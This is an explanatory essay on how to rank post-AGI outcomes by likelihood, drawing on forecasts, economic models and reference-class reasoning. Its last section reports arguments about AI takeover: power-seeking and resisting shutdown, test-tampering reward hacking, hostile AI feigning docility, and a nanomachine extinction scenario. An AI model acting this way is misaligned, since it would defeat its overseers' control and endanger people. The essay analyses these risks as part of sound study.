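# Ranking the possible outcomes of AGI by likelihood: why an order is hard to justify and how to weigh the scenarios

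## Four outcomes after AGI and what it means to rank them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Writers draw that line in different places, and many use a second term, artificial superintelligence (ASI), for AI far better than any person at such work. There is a large, mostly informal literature on what the world would be like after AGI, made up of essays, scenario collections and questions on forecasting websites. In much of it, the writer lists and describes a handful of futures, and often says which is most likely.

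Ranking these outcomes by likelihood is harder than it looks because nobody has watched a civilisation build AGI and live with the result. An insurer can say that a kitchen fire is more likely than a lightning strike because both have happened many times and been counted. An author who ranks one of these futures above another is relying on something other than a count of past cases, and often does not say what.

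### The outcomes

Inertia is the outcome in which AGI exists but institutions, jobs and daily life change slowly and remain recognisable. Ten years on, a county clerk might have software that could do her whole job, but procurement rules and a privacy law would confine it to drafting letters, and her children would sit much the same exams she did. This outcome requires a long gap between the arrival of AGI and its wide use. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives arguments on both sides. Companies found computers hard to adopt because they needed an IT department and security experts, whereas AGI could do that work itself and even plan the staff's training. The main reason to expect a longer gap is regulation, which according to the essay accounts for almost all the chance of one over ten years. But regulators have delayed even the driverless-taxi company Waymo by only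 about five years.

Complementarity means that AI changes work greatly, but people remain useful alongside it and keep control. For example, an accountant who used to prepare the books might spend the morning checking books prepared by a dozen AI agents, and the afternoon with clients who want a person to be accountable for them. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) describes a similar world under the name "Enduring Complementarity". In that world, some jobs disappear, but there is no mass unemployment. People move into managerial and relational roles until nearly everyone is some kind of manager. Labour loses some bargaining power to capital, and most people are fine.

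Extinction is the outcome in which AI causes the death of all humans. Since no human life remains to describe, accounts of this outcome focus on how it happens. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, call their version "Paperclipalypse". In it, AI systems that are hostile or indifferent to people appear to be docile tools until conditions are right for them to act, so the last day beforehand looks normal. Borretti adds a route that involves no rebellious AI, in which a legitimate government laboratory uses AI to run many more experiments on dangerous pathogens than it otherwise could, and one of the pathogens escapes. Catastrophe and disempowerment are wider categories than extinction, and authors blur the distinctions. *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts a future as "everyone dies" if the population falls by more than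 99.9% in the century after an AI takeover, which could leave almost eight million of eight billion people alive.

In a controlling utopia, people live well, but AI systems decide how society runs. A family has a good house, no serious illness and all the free time it wants. It can still vote, but the result changes nothing important, and it learns where the next city will be only when construction starts. An earlier version of this idea appears in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the book's twelve futures, including a "Benevolent Dictator" under which everyone knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. By late 2026, the usual word for the transition to such a society is "handover". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes it as humanity giving up control of its future to a godlike AI and living on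 as comfortable dependants.

These are working definitions, and the literature uses the labels loosely enough to cause misunderstandings. In Mironov's *Motivations and incentives around AGI* (2026), life stays close to today's in the "normal technology" future because AGI never arrives. Borretti's complementarity likewise sits on a branch where nobody reaches ASI, because the "G" in AGI "was never real". *A Medium Scenario* (2025) sorts futures into "low", "medium" and "high" by how much AI changes, and notes that these terms are not standard. So a person who calls the ordinary-looking future the most likely may only mean that AGI is a long way off, not that life would stay ordinary once AGI existed. Only the second claim is relevant to a ranking of outcomes after AGI.

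Each outcome also needs a date. Aaronson and Barak note that humanity could move from one of their worlds to another over time, and a decade of complementarity could easily come before any of the other three. The "endgames" post looks 100 to 200 years ahead or more, while other authors mean the next few years. Two people with opposite rankings may therefore agree entirely on the sequence of events but be ranking the outcomes for different years.

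### Credence and its rules

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Bets are the traditional way to give this number a meaning. Someone has a credence of 0.2 in a claim if they would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim turns out true and nothing if it turns out false. This corresponds to odds of four to one against the claim. In general, a credence of *p* corresponds to odds of (1 − *p*)/*p* to one against.

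*Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. In October 2025, the 142 people who had answered it together put the probability at 2%, or odds of 49 to one against. Nobody could collect on a winning bet that humans will go extinct, but the forecast can be understood through a comparison instead. A forecaster who gives 2% considers extinction as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, two of which are red.

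Credences over a partition, a list of outcomes that do not overlap and leave nothing out, must follow three rules. No credence can be below 0, the credence in "one or the other" of two outcomes is the sum of their credences, and all the credences add up to 1. The argument for the last rule is that anyone who breaks it will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a person's credences in four outcomes are 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2. The person will pay $1.20 for four tickets, one for each outcome, but only one ticket will pay $1, so the person loses 20 cents whichever outcome occurs. If the credences add up to 0.8, the person will sell the four tickets for 80 cents and owe $1 on one of them, which also loses 20 cents.

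The four outcomes after AGI do not cover every possibility. In Borretti's "Permanent Underclass", ordinary AI automates almost every job and people live off capital or welfare, which does not fit comfortably into any of the four. A complete list therefore needs a catch-all category.

Another rule applies to outcomes that require several steps. The credence in two things both happening is the credence in the first multiplied by the conditional probability of the second, which is the credence in it assuming the first has happened. *What are the odds?* (2025) applies this rule to an argument in which humanity has four layers of safety: AI hits a technical plateau, society stops its development, people succeed in aligning it (giving it goals compatible with human survival), or oversight catches it in time. Doom follows only if all four fail, so its probability is the chance that the first layer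 fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of these four factors is 0.6, the product is about 0.13. Raising each to 0.8, a modest change of opinion about every layer, roughly triples the product to about 0.41.

The same arithmetic can be applied to Borretti's decision tree, which has six questions and ten outcomes. The first question is whether anyone reaches ASI. If no one does, the outcome is Permanent Underclass if lesser AI automates almost all jobs, and Enduring Complementarity if it doesn't. If someone does, the next question is whether people solve alignment. If they fail, the result is either Classic Doom or a future in which the AI has its own aims but leaves humanity in peace. If they succeed, the outcome depends on the kind of alignment and, in some cases, on the number of ASIs. The possible results include a world state, a concentration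 of power and a lone sovereign AI. Two further outcomes, extinction through misuse and a political halt to AI, branch off directly from the present. Borretti attaches no probabilities, but a reader could set those two outcomes aside and assign, say, 0.6 to reaching ASI, 0.5 to failing to align it if it is reached, and 0.4 to that failure being fatal. Multiplying these gives 0.12 for Classic Doom.

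The difficulty is that those three numbers are invented. The rules govern how credences fit together, but not where they should come from. A person who puts 97% on inertia and 1% on each of the other outcomes obeys them, and so does a person who puts 97% on extinction.

### What an order leaves open

Someone who ranks outcomes from most to least likely commits to much less than someone who gives each outcome a probability. Take two people who both rank inertia first, complementarity second, controlling utopia third and extinction last, and assume for simplicity that no other outcomes are possible. One gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the other gives them 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%. The first person thinks inertia is four times as likely as extinction, while the second thinks the two are almost equally likely. The first also thinks inertia is more likely than controlling utopia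 and extinction combined (40% against 30%), while the second thinks it is much less likely (28% against 46%). Both think inertia probably won't happen, even though they rank it first.

Ranking four exhaustive outcomes in a strict order of likelihood sets only loose limits on their probabilities. The first must be above 25%, the second below 50%, the third below a third and the last below 25%. Even such a loose claim needs defending, because there are 24 possible strict orders and anyone who picks one has to explain why each outcome is more likely than the next.

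Aaronson and Barak's five worlds show how easily people can choose a different set of outcomes. Besides Paperclipalypse, they describe four. In "AI-Fizzle", the technology stalls, much as nuclear power did. In "Futurama", AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one but remains a tool, and the results are mostly good. "AI-Dystopia" starts from similar technical assumptions but leads to surveillance, lost jobs and entrenched inequality. In "Singularia", the closest of the five to a controlling utopia, AI systems improve themselves without human help and treat people as benevolent gods would. Aaronson and Barak decline to give probabilities, do not try to be exhaustive, and acknowledge that people might disagree about whether a given world is Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

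Forecasters supplied the probabilities anyway. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) runs until 2050 and had 230 forecasters in July 2025. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has at least two markets on the same five worlds. The site's moderators are to decide the answer to *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* in 2150, while the market's creator decides the answer to *Which AI future will we get?*

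| World | Forecast question to 2050 | Market that moderators settle | Market that its creator settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |

Paperclipalypse ranks fourth, last and second in the three columns. Singularia comes first in one column, two points ahead of Futurama, but a ranking alone would not show the size of that gap. Forecasts can also change without altering the ranking. By October 2025, Metaculus had 245 forecasters and its figures for each of the top three worlds had shifted by up to three points, but their order stayed the same. None of these figures deserves much weight as a forecast. According to the description of the moderators' market, both 2050 and 2150 are too far off for anyone to bet for profit. The other market's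 creator calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use its own prices as a guide when settling it, so traders are partly betting on how others will bet.

### Likelihood, desirability, priority

Many published rankings of AGI outcomes are not ordered by likelihood. The clearest example is the "endgames" post, which ranks twelve end states by its author's preference. An aligned superintelligence that respects all sentient life comes first, and a world with no superintelligence comes third. "Everyone dies" comes tenth, above two futures in which the survivors would rather be dead, and an AI accidentally built to maximise human suffering comes last. The post contains little about likelihood beyond passing remarks, such as that the twelfth outcome would require someone to flip a minus sign in the AI's training.

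People can expect an outcome they don't prefer. Teslo reports talking to someone who builds AI at one of the big laboratories and expects a benevolent AI to end up ruling humanity. This person did not prefer that outcome, but thought it the only option left once superintelligence exists, and still much better than everyone dying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, similarly writes that the only plan that avoids handover, without being at least as doomed, is not to build superintelligent AI. Neither Mowshowitz nor the AI builder is recommending rule by AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, finds the idea popular in some AI circles in San Francisco and Berkeley and extremely unpopular with the general public. What people want bears on likelihood only indirectly, to the extent that the people who build AI get what they want, and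 Teslo cautions that closeness to a technology is a poor guide to predicting its effects on society.

Some authors deliberately separate how likely a future is from how desirable it is. The forum post *60+ Possible Futures* asks readers how much probability they would give each future on its list and which futures they would like to make more likely. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* presented the scenario AI 2027 as a forecast, with one branch ending in AI takeover and the other in a utopia of sorts. The successor to that scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, is "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the project considers the plan plausible enough to aim for.

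Scenarios can also be ranked by priority for action, and this third order need not match either of the others. Aaronson and Barak argue that if the assumptions behind Paperclipalypse hold, nothing short of draconian regulation would help, so one might concentrate on the other worlds however likely Paperclipalypse is. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, favored scenarios that matter most for policymaking. A scenario can rank first for action because it is easy to prevent, or because nobody else is working on it, even if it is the least likely on the list.

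### The question and four answers to it

Justifying the claim that one outcome is likelier than another requires evidence or argument that favours it over the other. Preferring an outcome or considering it more urgent is not a reason to rank it as likelier. Coherence is not enough either, because a coherent set of credences can put any of the four outcomes on top.

There are roughly four positions on how to rank these outcomes. The first is that continuity is most likely, either through inertia or complementarity, because societies have absorbed powerful technologies before and did so slowly. The second is that transformation is most likely, either through extinction or rule by AI, because systems more capable than people would not stay under human direction for long. The third is that no ranking is justified, because there are no past cases to count and no agreed theory to use instead. The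 fourth is that the evidence supports only some comparisons, so an honest ranking leaves certain outcomes unranked against each other.

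## The case that inertia or complementarity is most likely

The best-known defence of continuity is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, even though both changed most of what people do, because the changes took decades and people directed them.

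Narayanan and Kapoor write in a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. Their "normal technology" future can therefore come after AGI, unlike Mironov's.

### From a new method to a changed society

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to daily life into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, sometimes only after laws and organisations have changed. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does little to speed up the other three.

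Turning a method into a working product takes time. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had partly been relying on diagnoses doctors had already made. Mistakes like this may come to light only in use, and where mistakes can kill, people extend use slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes the same point by comparing driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. Driverless cars also improve through a loop, since better technology lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But that loop took over two decades, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the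 last.

Diffusion can take longer still. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. Some institutions never make such changes. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

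Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control, with a growing share of everyone's job consisting of controlling AI. That amounts to inertia in the early decades, turning gradually into complementarity. They call this the "median outcome" and attach no probabilities, but a median outcome need not be the most likely one. If someone gives 30% to little change, 25% to moderate change and 45% to radical change, the median is moderate change, which is the least likely of the three. However, they also call sudden economic effects implausible and the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, so it is fair to read them as ranking continuity first.

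The claim extends to AI far more advanced than today's, but no further. The essay argues that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. It therefore doesn't rank outcomes for the century after AGI.

The follow-ups from 2026 keep this framework and are more open about what could break it. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) holds that the framework is correct unless and until a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Even then, Narayanan doesn't expect a laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. In a Substack note, Narayanan predicts that automating 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not bring a discontinuity either,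 because people would still do the essential work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. Narayanan does think people could lose control under "full RSI", a closed loop without people in it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the pace to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve.

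Slow diffusion is not a reason to rank extinction lower. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks. A would-be bioterrorist with an excellent AI adviser still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and master techniques that nobody has written down. The guide also asserts that people can keep control of AI systems without first aligning them, and that this does not seem particularly hard. These claims need a defence separate from the case for slow diffusion. Someone can accept the whole argument from dynamos and factory layouts and still rank extinction first,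 and the guide grants that it is coherent to accept one set of arguments without the other.

### Why people might stay useful

Slow diffusion only delays the effects of AGI. For complementarity to last, people must still be worth employing once the delays have run out.

Inertia or complementarity might be most likely partly because work has bottlenecks. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes much knowledge work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. AI compresses the middle layer. If a software project needs two weeks of deciding, five of coding and three of delivery, and AI does the coding instantly, the project takes five weeks instead of ten. The team's output doubles, but no further improvement in coding can speed the project up. According to Narayanan, many companies have reached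 the point where AI writes nearly all their code, and they still need engineers. This is good evidence against a threshold of capability that triggers mass layoffs, but weaker evidence about AGI, which would be about as good as skilled people at deciding too. For the bottleneck to remain after AGI, people would have to be needed for some reason other than skill, such as a customer's trust or a legal requirement that someone answer for the result.

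Another reason is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used in the early nineteenth century to explain why a country gains from trade even with a partner that is better at making everything. Say an hour of computing can produce 100 pages of research or care plans for 10 patients, while a person can produce one page or one care plan in an hour. The machine is far better at both jobs, but a person who writes one care plan frees six minutes of computing. That is enough for 10 pages of research, ten times what the person could have written. Employing the person therefore brings some gain as long as computing is scarce.

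The argument shows that people will have work, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. Nobody has a reason to pay more for the person's hour than six minutes of computing would cost. If an hour of computing costs $500, the person can earn up to $50 an hour. If companies build so many machines that the price falls to $5, the most the person can earn is 50 cents an hour, however great their comparative advantage.

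The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that automating a task tends to make the result cheap, and workers move on to tasks that machines do not yet do, including some that nobody has thought of yet. A household that spends almost nothing on software or manufactured goods can spend its money on a teacher, a nurse or a live band. Demand for such work could persist even if AI did everything better, because customers are partly paying for a person. How many jobs it would support depends on people's tastes in such a world, which no one has been able to observe. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, add that developers can choose to build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. But they also complain that too much AI research is devoted to replacement, so this is more a reason to think complementarity is possible than likely.

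Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, reaches a much less comfortable conclusion by asking which input to production is scarce. Before industrialisation, output was *Y* = *A F*(*T*, *L*), where *A* is technology, *T* is land, *L* is labour and *F* describes how the inputs combine. Land was fixed, and population grew until workers earned just enough to survive. In the industrial age, output became *Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L*). Capital, *K*, could be produced in quantity and labour became the scarce input, so wages rose about 20-fold along with output. After AGI, and assuming that robots soon follow, the equation becomes *Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *M* stands for machines that can do anything a worker can. The plus sign means that machines and workers are interchangeable, so building another machine has the same effect on wages as adding another worker, and firms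 can keep building machines without limit.

Korinek and Donghyun Suh model the transition to AGI in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They split human work into small tasks that differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. In a simplified version, every unit of output requires all the tasks in fixed proportions, and machines are plentiful. When machines do half the tasks, the whole workforce can concentrate on the other half, and output per worker is twice what it would be without machines. It is ten times as high when machines do 90% of the tasks, and a hundred times as high at 99%. Labour is the scarce input throughout, so wages rise too. Once machines can do every task, an hour of work is worth only what it costs to have a machine do it.

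Whether wages keep rising therefore depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. Suppose that the share of tasks more complex than some level *c* is 1/*c*, and that machines can do every task up to a certain threshold of complexity. Each time the threshold doubles, the share left for people halves but never reaches zero, and wages can rise forever. Now suppose the pattern is the same, except that no human task is more complex than 1,000. When the threshold reaches 512, people still have about 0.1% of the tasks, compared with 0.2% without the ceiling, and wages are higher than ever. After one more doubling, machines can do every task and wages collapse. In Korinek and Suh's full model, wages can fall even before that if automation advances faster than the supply of machines grows and displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks.

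A long period of rising wages would thus be poor evidence that wages will keep rising, because both versions produce one. Wages stay up in the version without a ceiling because it assumes there will always be enough human tasks too complex for the machines of the time. The human brain is finite, which is some reason to expect a ceiling on that complexity. Korinek and Suh count AI as AGI only when it can do every task that people can do, so AGI never arrives in the version without a ceiling. If AGI instead means AI that matches skilled people at *nearly* all cognitive work, complementarity can outlast AGI, but only through the remaining work that AI can't match.

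The same problem reduces the weight of economists' agreement. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts that run from marginal gains in output to explosive growth. It concludes that they differ so much largely because AI researchers anticipate AGI and most economists do not. A forecast of modest change that leaves out AGI may be right about the next decade, but it doesn't support ranking continuity as the most likely outcome after AGI.

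Not everyone who expects continuity expects people to keep their jobs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) groups together a broad set of views on which AI automates much of human work without remaking or ending civilisation. Some people who hold these views expect partial automation, while others expect machines to replace workers almost completely, with people taking part in the economy only as owners and consumers. Both groups think extinction is unlikely, but the outcome the second group expects is neither inertia nor complementarity.

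### Counting past cases

The appeal to electricity relies on a general method, which starts from how often each result occurred in similar past cases. Forecasters call those cases a reference class. In the case for continuity, the reference class is powerful technologies. People have introduced many of them, and none has ended humanity or taken over its government.

An event that has never occurred can still have a probability above zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate that probability, now known as the rule of succession. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance of happening in every trial, and that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

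The rule can be derived by imagining balls rolled on a table. The first ball is equally likely to stop anywhere between the left and right edges. Its distance from the left edge, as a fraction of the table's width, represents the unknown chance. Each trial is another ball rolled the same way, and the event happens if that ball stops to the left of where the first one stopped.

Having *n* trials without the event means that the marker ball lies furthest left of *n* + 1 balls. Every ball is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the probability of this is 1/(*n* + 1). Having *m* further trials without the event means that the marker lies furthest left of all *n* + *m* + 1 balls, which has probability 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the conditional probability of *m* more quiet trials after *n* quiet ones:

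(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance of at least one event in the next *m* trials is whatever remains:

1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Now let the event be "a technology ends humanity". If each year since the early Industrial Revolution is a trial, there have been about 200 trials without the event, and the chance that it happens in the next 25 years is 25/226, or about 11%. If each major technology is a trial, and there have been 20 without the event, the chance that the next one ends humanity is 1/22, or about 4.5%. Changing the unit of counting cuts the answer by more than half, and neither calculation uses any facts about AI.

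The estimate depends on how many past technologies AGI is equivalent to, not on how finely time is divided. Counting in months gives 300/2,701, which is still about 11%. Twenty technologies in 200 years is one per decade, so at the old pace the next 25 years would bring two and a half, and the formula would again give about 11%. The lower figure comes from treating AGI as a single technology. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summarises a rival view that superintelligence might compress a century of technological progress into a decade. On that view, AGI is equivalent to ten technologies, and the same formula gives 10/31, or about 32%.

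The start date is just as open to choice. Counting from the appearance of anatomically modern humans, who have used tools throughout their roughly 300,000 years, makes the risk tiny. Someone else might count only machines as capable as people as relevant trials, but there have been none, so the rule would return the probability it started with.

| What counts as a trial | Past trials | Future trials | Chance of extinction |
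|---|---|---|---|
| A year of human existence | 300,000 | 25 | 0.008% |
| A major technology | 20 | 1 | 4.5% |
| A year since early industrialisation | 200 | 25 | 11% |
| A major technology, with AGI worth ten | 20 | 10 | 32% |
| A machine as capable as people | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The opening assumption is questionable, because few people would have put the chance that the first technology ends humanity at 50% before seeing any technology. Another standard assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, lowers the estimate after 20 harmless technologies from 4.5% to 2.4%.

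The clean record is also biased, because nobody would be around to record a failure. If each major technology had carried a 10% risk of extinction, humanity would have had about a 12% chance of surviving 20 of them, and the survivors would see the same record that people see today. People disagree about how far to discount the record for this reason, but any discount makes past safety less reassuring.

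Taken at face value, the count of 20 technologies does support continuity. None of the 20 has caused human extinction or taken over government, so the count gives extinction and rule by AI a probability of about 4.5% each. That leaves roughly 90% for all other outcomes. These estimates are reliable only if AGI belongs in the same category as those technologies.

### Which past cases resemble AGI?

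Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These spread into nearly every industry over decades, and people stayed in charge.

The agricultural and industrial revolutions are only two cases, but they might be a better match for a change as large as AGI. Humanity survived both and went on governing itself, so extinction and rule by AI still look unlikely. Inertia looks much less likely, because both revolutions eventually changed daily life beyond recognition. Foragers became farmers, and later most farmers' descendants moved to factories and offices. Complementarity also loses some support. In Korinek's account, labour was cheap throughout the farming era and became the scarce input only in the industrial one. On that view, high wages for ordinary work are specific to the industrial era, and a third revolution could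 end them.

Continuity looks least likely in the class of cases where a more capable species met a less capable one. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe, although researchers still argue about how much competition contributed. Gorillas survive where people leave them enough forest. People feed cattle and dogs but also decide how they live. If AGI belongs in this class, extinction and life under another's rule move to the top of the ranking, and continuity lacks precedents.

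Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor say that AGI fits poorly in the class of technologies. *ai is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, objects to inferring from AI's gradual impacts that it is continuous with past technologies. The impacts may well be gradual at first, but that does not settle what kind of thing AI is. O'Neill and colleagues name four features that are likely to make AI highly transformative: it is a general-purpose technology, it substitutes directly for thinking, it can make decisions without human intervention, and it has the potential to improve itself. AI shares the first feature with the steam engine, but they write that no previous technology could accelerate its own development without people.

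Every technology is unique in some way, so AI's uniqueness alone is not enough. Electricity was the first technology to deliver power instantly to a machine miles away, but its benefits still took 40 years to arrive. A difference matters if it removes something that caused the earlier delay. Electrification was slow partly because people had to work out new factory layouts by trial and error, and AGI could do much of that planning itself. *My AI Opinions* makes a similar point about the computer specialists firms once had to hire. But electrification was also slow because owners, workers and governments had to agree to change, and a cleverer machine does not remove the need for clinical trials, licences or the consent of those who stand to lose.

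The species class needs the same scrutiny. Humans pushed other animals aside because they wanted the land and food. AI systems have so far spread because companies build them and customers pay for them. The comparison therefore holds only if AI systems come to pursue ends of their own and people cannot stop them. The histories of the Neanderthals and the dynamo cannot establish whether this will happen, because it depends on how AI systems work.

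How well a reference class supports a forecast depends on the causal story that connects it to AGI, and people can test parts of that story now. If technology is the right class, long delays should persist even where AI can do the work of implementation and few laws restrict its use. Software is the obvious place to check. Companies there still need engineers after AI has taken over the coding, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If software firms began to reorganise themselves within months, with hardly any people involved, that would be evidence against it. A slow start elsewhere in the economy is only weak evidence for their view, since people who expect a late but sudden transformation also expect a slow start.

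Recursive self-improvement is the hardest test of this case. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it is achieved, although they also argue that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI. Continuity's place in the ranking therefore depends on how likely recursive self-improvement is and how likely continuity would be with and without it. Suppose someone gives continuity a 90% chance without recursive self-improvement and a 30% chance with it. If recursive self-improvement has a 50% probability, continuity gets 60%. If it has an 85% probability, continuity gets 39%, and another outcome could be more likely.

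The ranking depends on the probability of the loop once AGI exists, which should be higher than its probability today because AI research is cognitive work, and AGI by definition matches skilled people at nearly all such work. The exception that Narayanan and Kapoor set aside is therefore much more likely under the ranking's assumption that AGI exists. Defenders of ranking continuity first have to show either that people would still be necessary for AI research, or that the outside world would slow down self-improving AI about as much as it slowed down electricity.

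## The case that extinction or rule by AI is most likely

The case for ranking extinction or rule by AI as most likely is based on how very capable AI systems would work, so it doesn't require a count of past cases. Its defenders expect AI to become far more capable than people. They also expect developers to struggle to give it the right goals, and competition to push them to build it anyway. People would then lose control of the future, and the AI's goals would determine whether they died or lived in comfort.

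### How people could lose control

AI progress is unlikely to stop at human ability, because that level reflects the limits of one organ, the brain. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while modern computers run at about two billion cycles a second. The skull also limits the brain's size, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

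These advantages are more worrying because developers cannot directly specify a system's goals. They reward behaviour during training, and different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A coding model rewarded whenever its program passes a test might end up aiming to write good programs or to pass tests by whatever means work. Developers may not find out which until the model gets a chance to tamper with a test. Scott Alexander notes in *My AI Opinions* that many current AI systems already cheat.

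A wrong goal is more dangerous if the AI system also seeks power to achieve it. Money, computers and staying switched on help with almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Suppose a system can bring about any of ten outcomes, one by letting people switch it off and nine by staying on. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, there is a nine in ten chance that it needs to stay on to achieve that goal.

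Researchers have proved theorems along these lines in formal models of decision-making. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that many of the theorems face some or all of five challenges. One weakness appears even in the simple calculation, which treats goals as if training picked them at random. A company that rewards its models for accepting shutdown makes a goal that favours the tenth outcome more likely. Finding out how often real training produces power-seeking therefore requires experiments.

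Competition gives developers a reason to go ahead despite such doubts. Safety measures can be expensive or make a system less capable, a burden researchers call the alignment tax. Carlsmith expects it to put cautious developers at a disadvantage without strong coordination. Fear of AI can even lead a company to build it faster. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticises a plan that Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which safety-minded companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. He objects that in practice this is the same as an openly domineering race, since both plans assume that the good side must get there first.

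Companies also have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar accident, because customers, courts and regulators punish carelessness. But these pressures deter a company less when the risk is extinction, since it would bear only a tiny part of the loss and nobody would survive to sue it.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, are the best-known defenders of the view that AI would kill everyone. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes that claim about superintelligence built with anything like present methods. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, makes much the same case more briefly.

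The argument begins with the claim that AI won't stay at human level for long. In the board game Go, within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This is good evidence that AI progress doesn't have to stop at human level. It is weaker evidence that AI will pass human level as quickly in other fields, because a program can practise Go against itself, as AlphaZero did with chess, but can't practise running a government that way.

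Bensinger and colleagues then argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that these goals would very likely be the wrong ones. The book compares training to evolution, which rewarded people's ancestors for eating energy-rich food. People ended up with a taste for sweetness, and they now make sweeteners with almost no energy. Training might likewise leave an AI with a taste for something that accompanied good behaviour in the laboratory but has little to do with it elsewhere.

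The last step is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, even if it were not hostile to people. People use land and energy that it could use for other things, and they might try to switch it off or build a rival. One objection is that greater capability makes it easier to leave people alone. Humans could wipe out many kinds of deep-sea fish but have no reason to. But humans have also driven many species to extinction by clearing forests for farmland, without wishing them harm. Which comparison fits depends on how much of the Earth the AI would use up in pursuing its goals.

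In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares describes how an AI might design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. He thinks the main obstacle to building them is the quality of the thinking required, because an AI could earn money anonymously online and hire people to do the laboratory work. In his replies, Carlsmith finds stories of AI takeover harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about bioterrorists applies here too, since some of the necessary laboratory techniques aren't written down anywhere. A superintelligence might work them out, but it would probably need experiments, which would give people time to notice.

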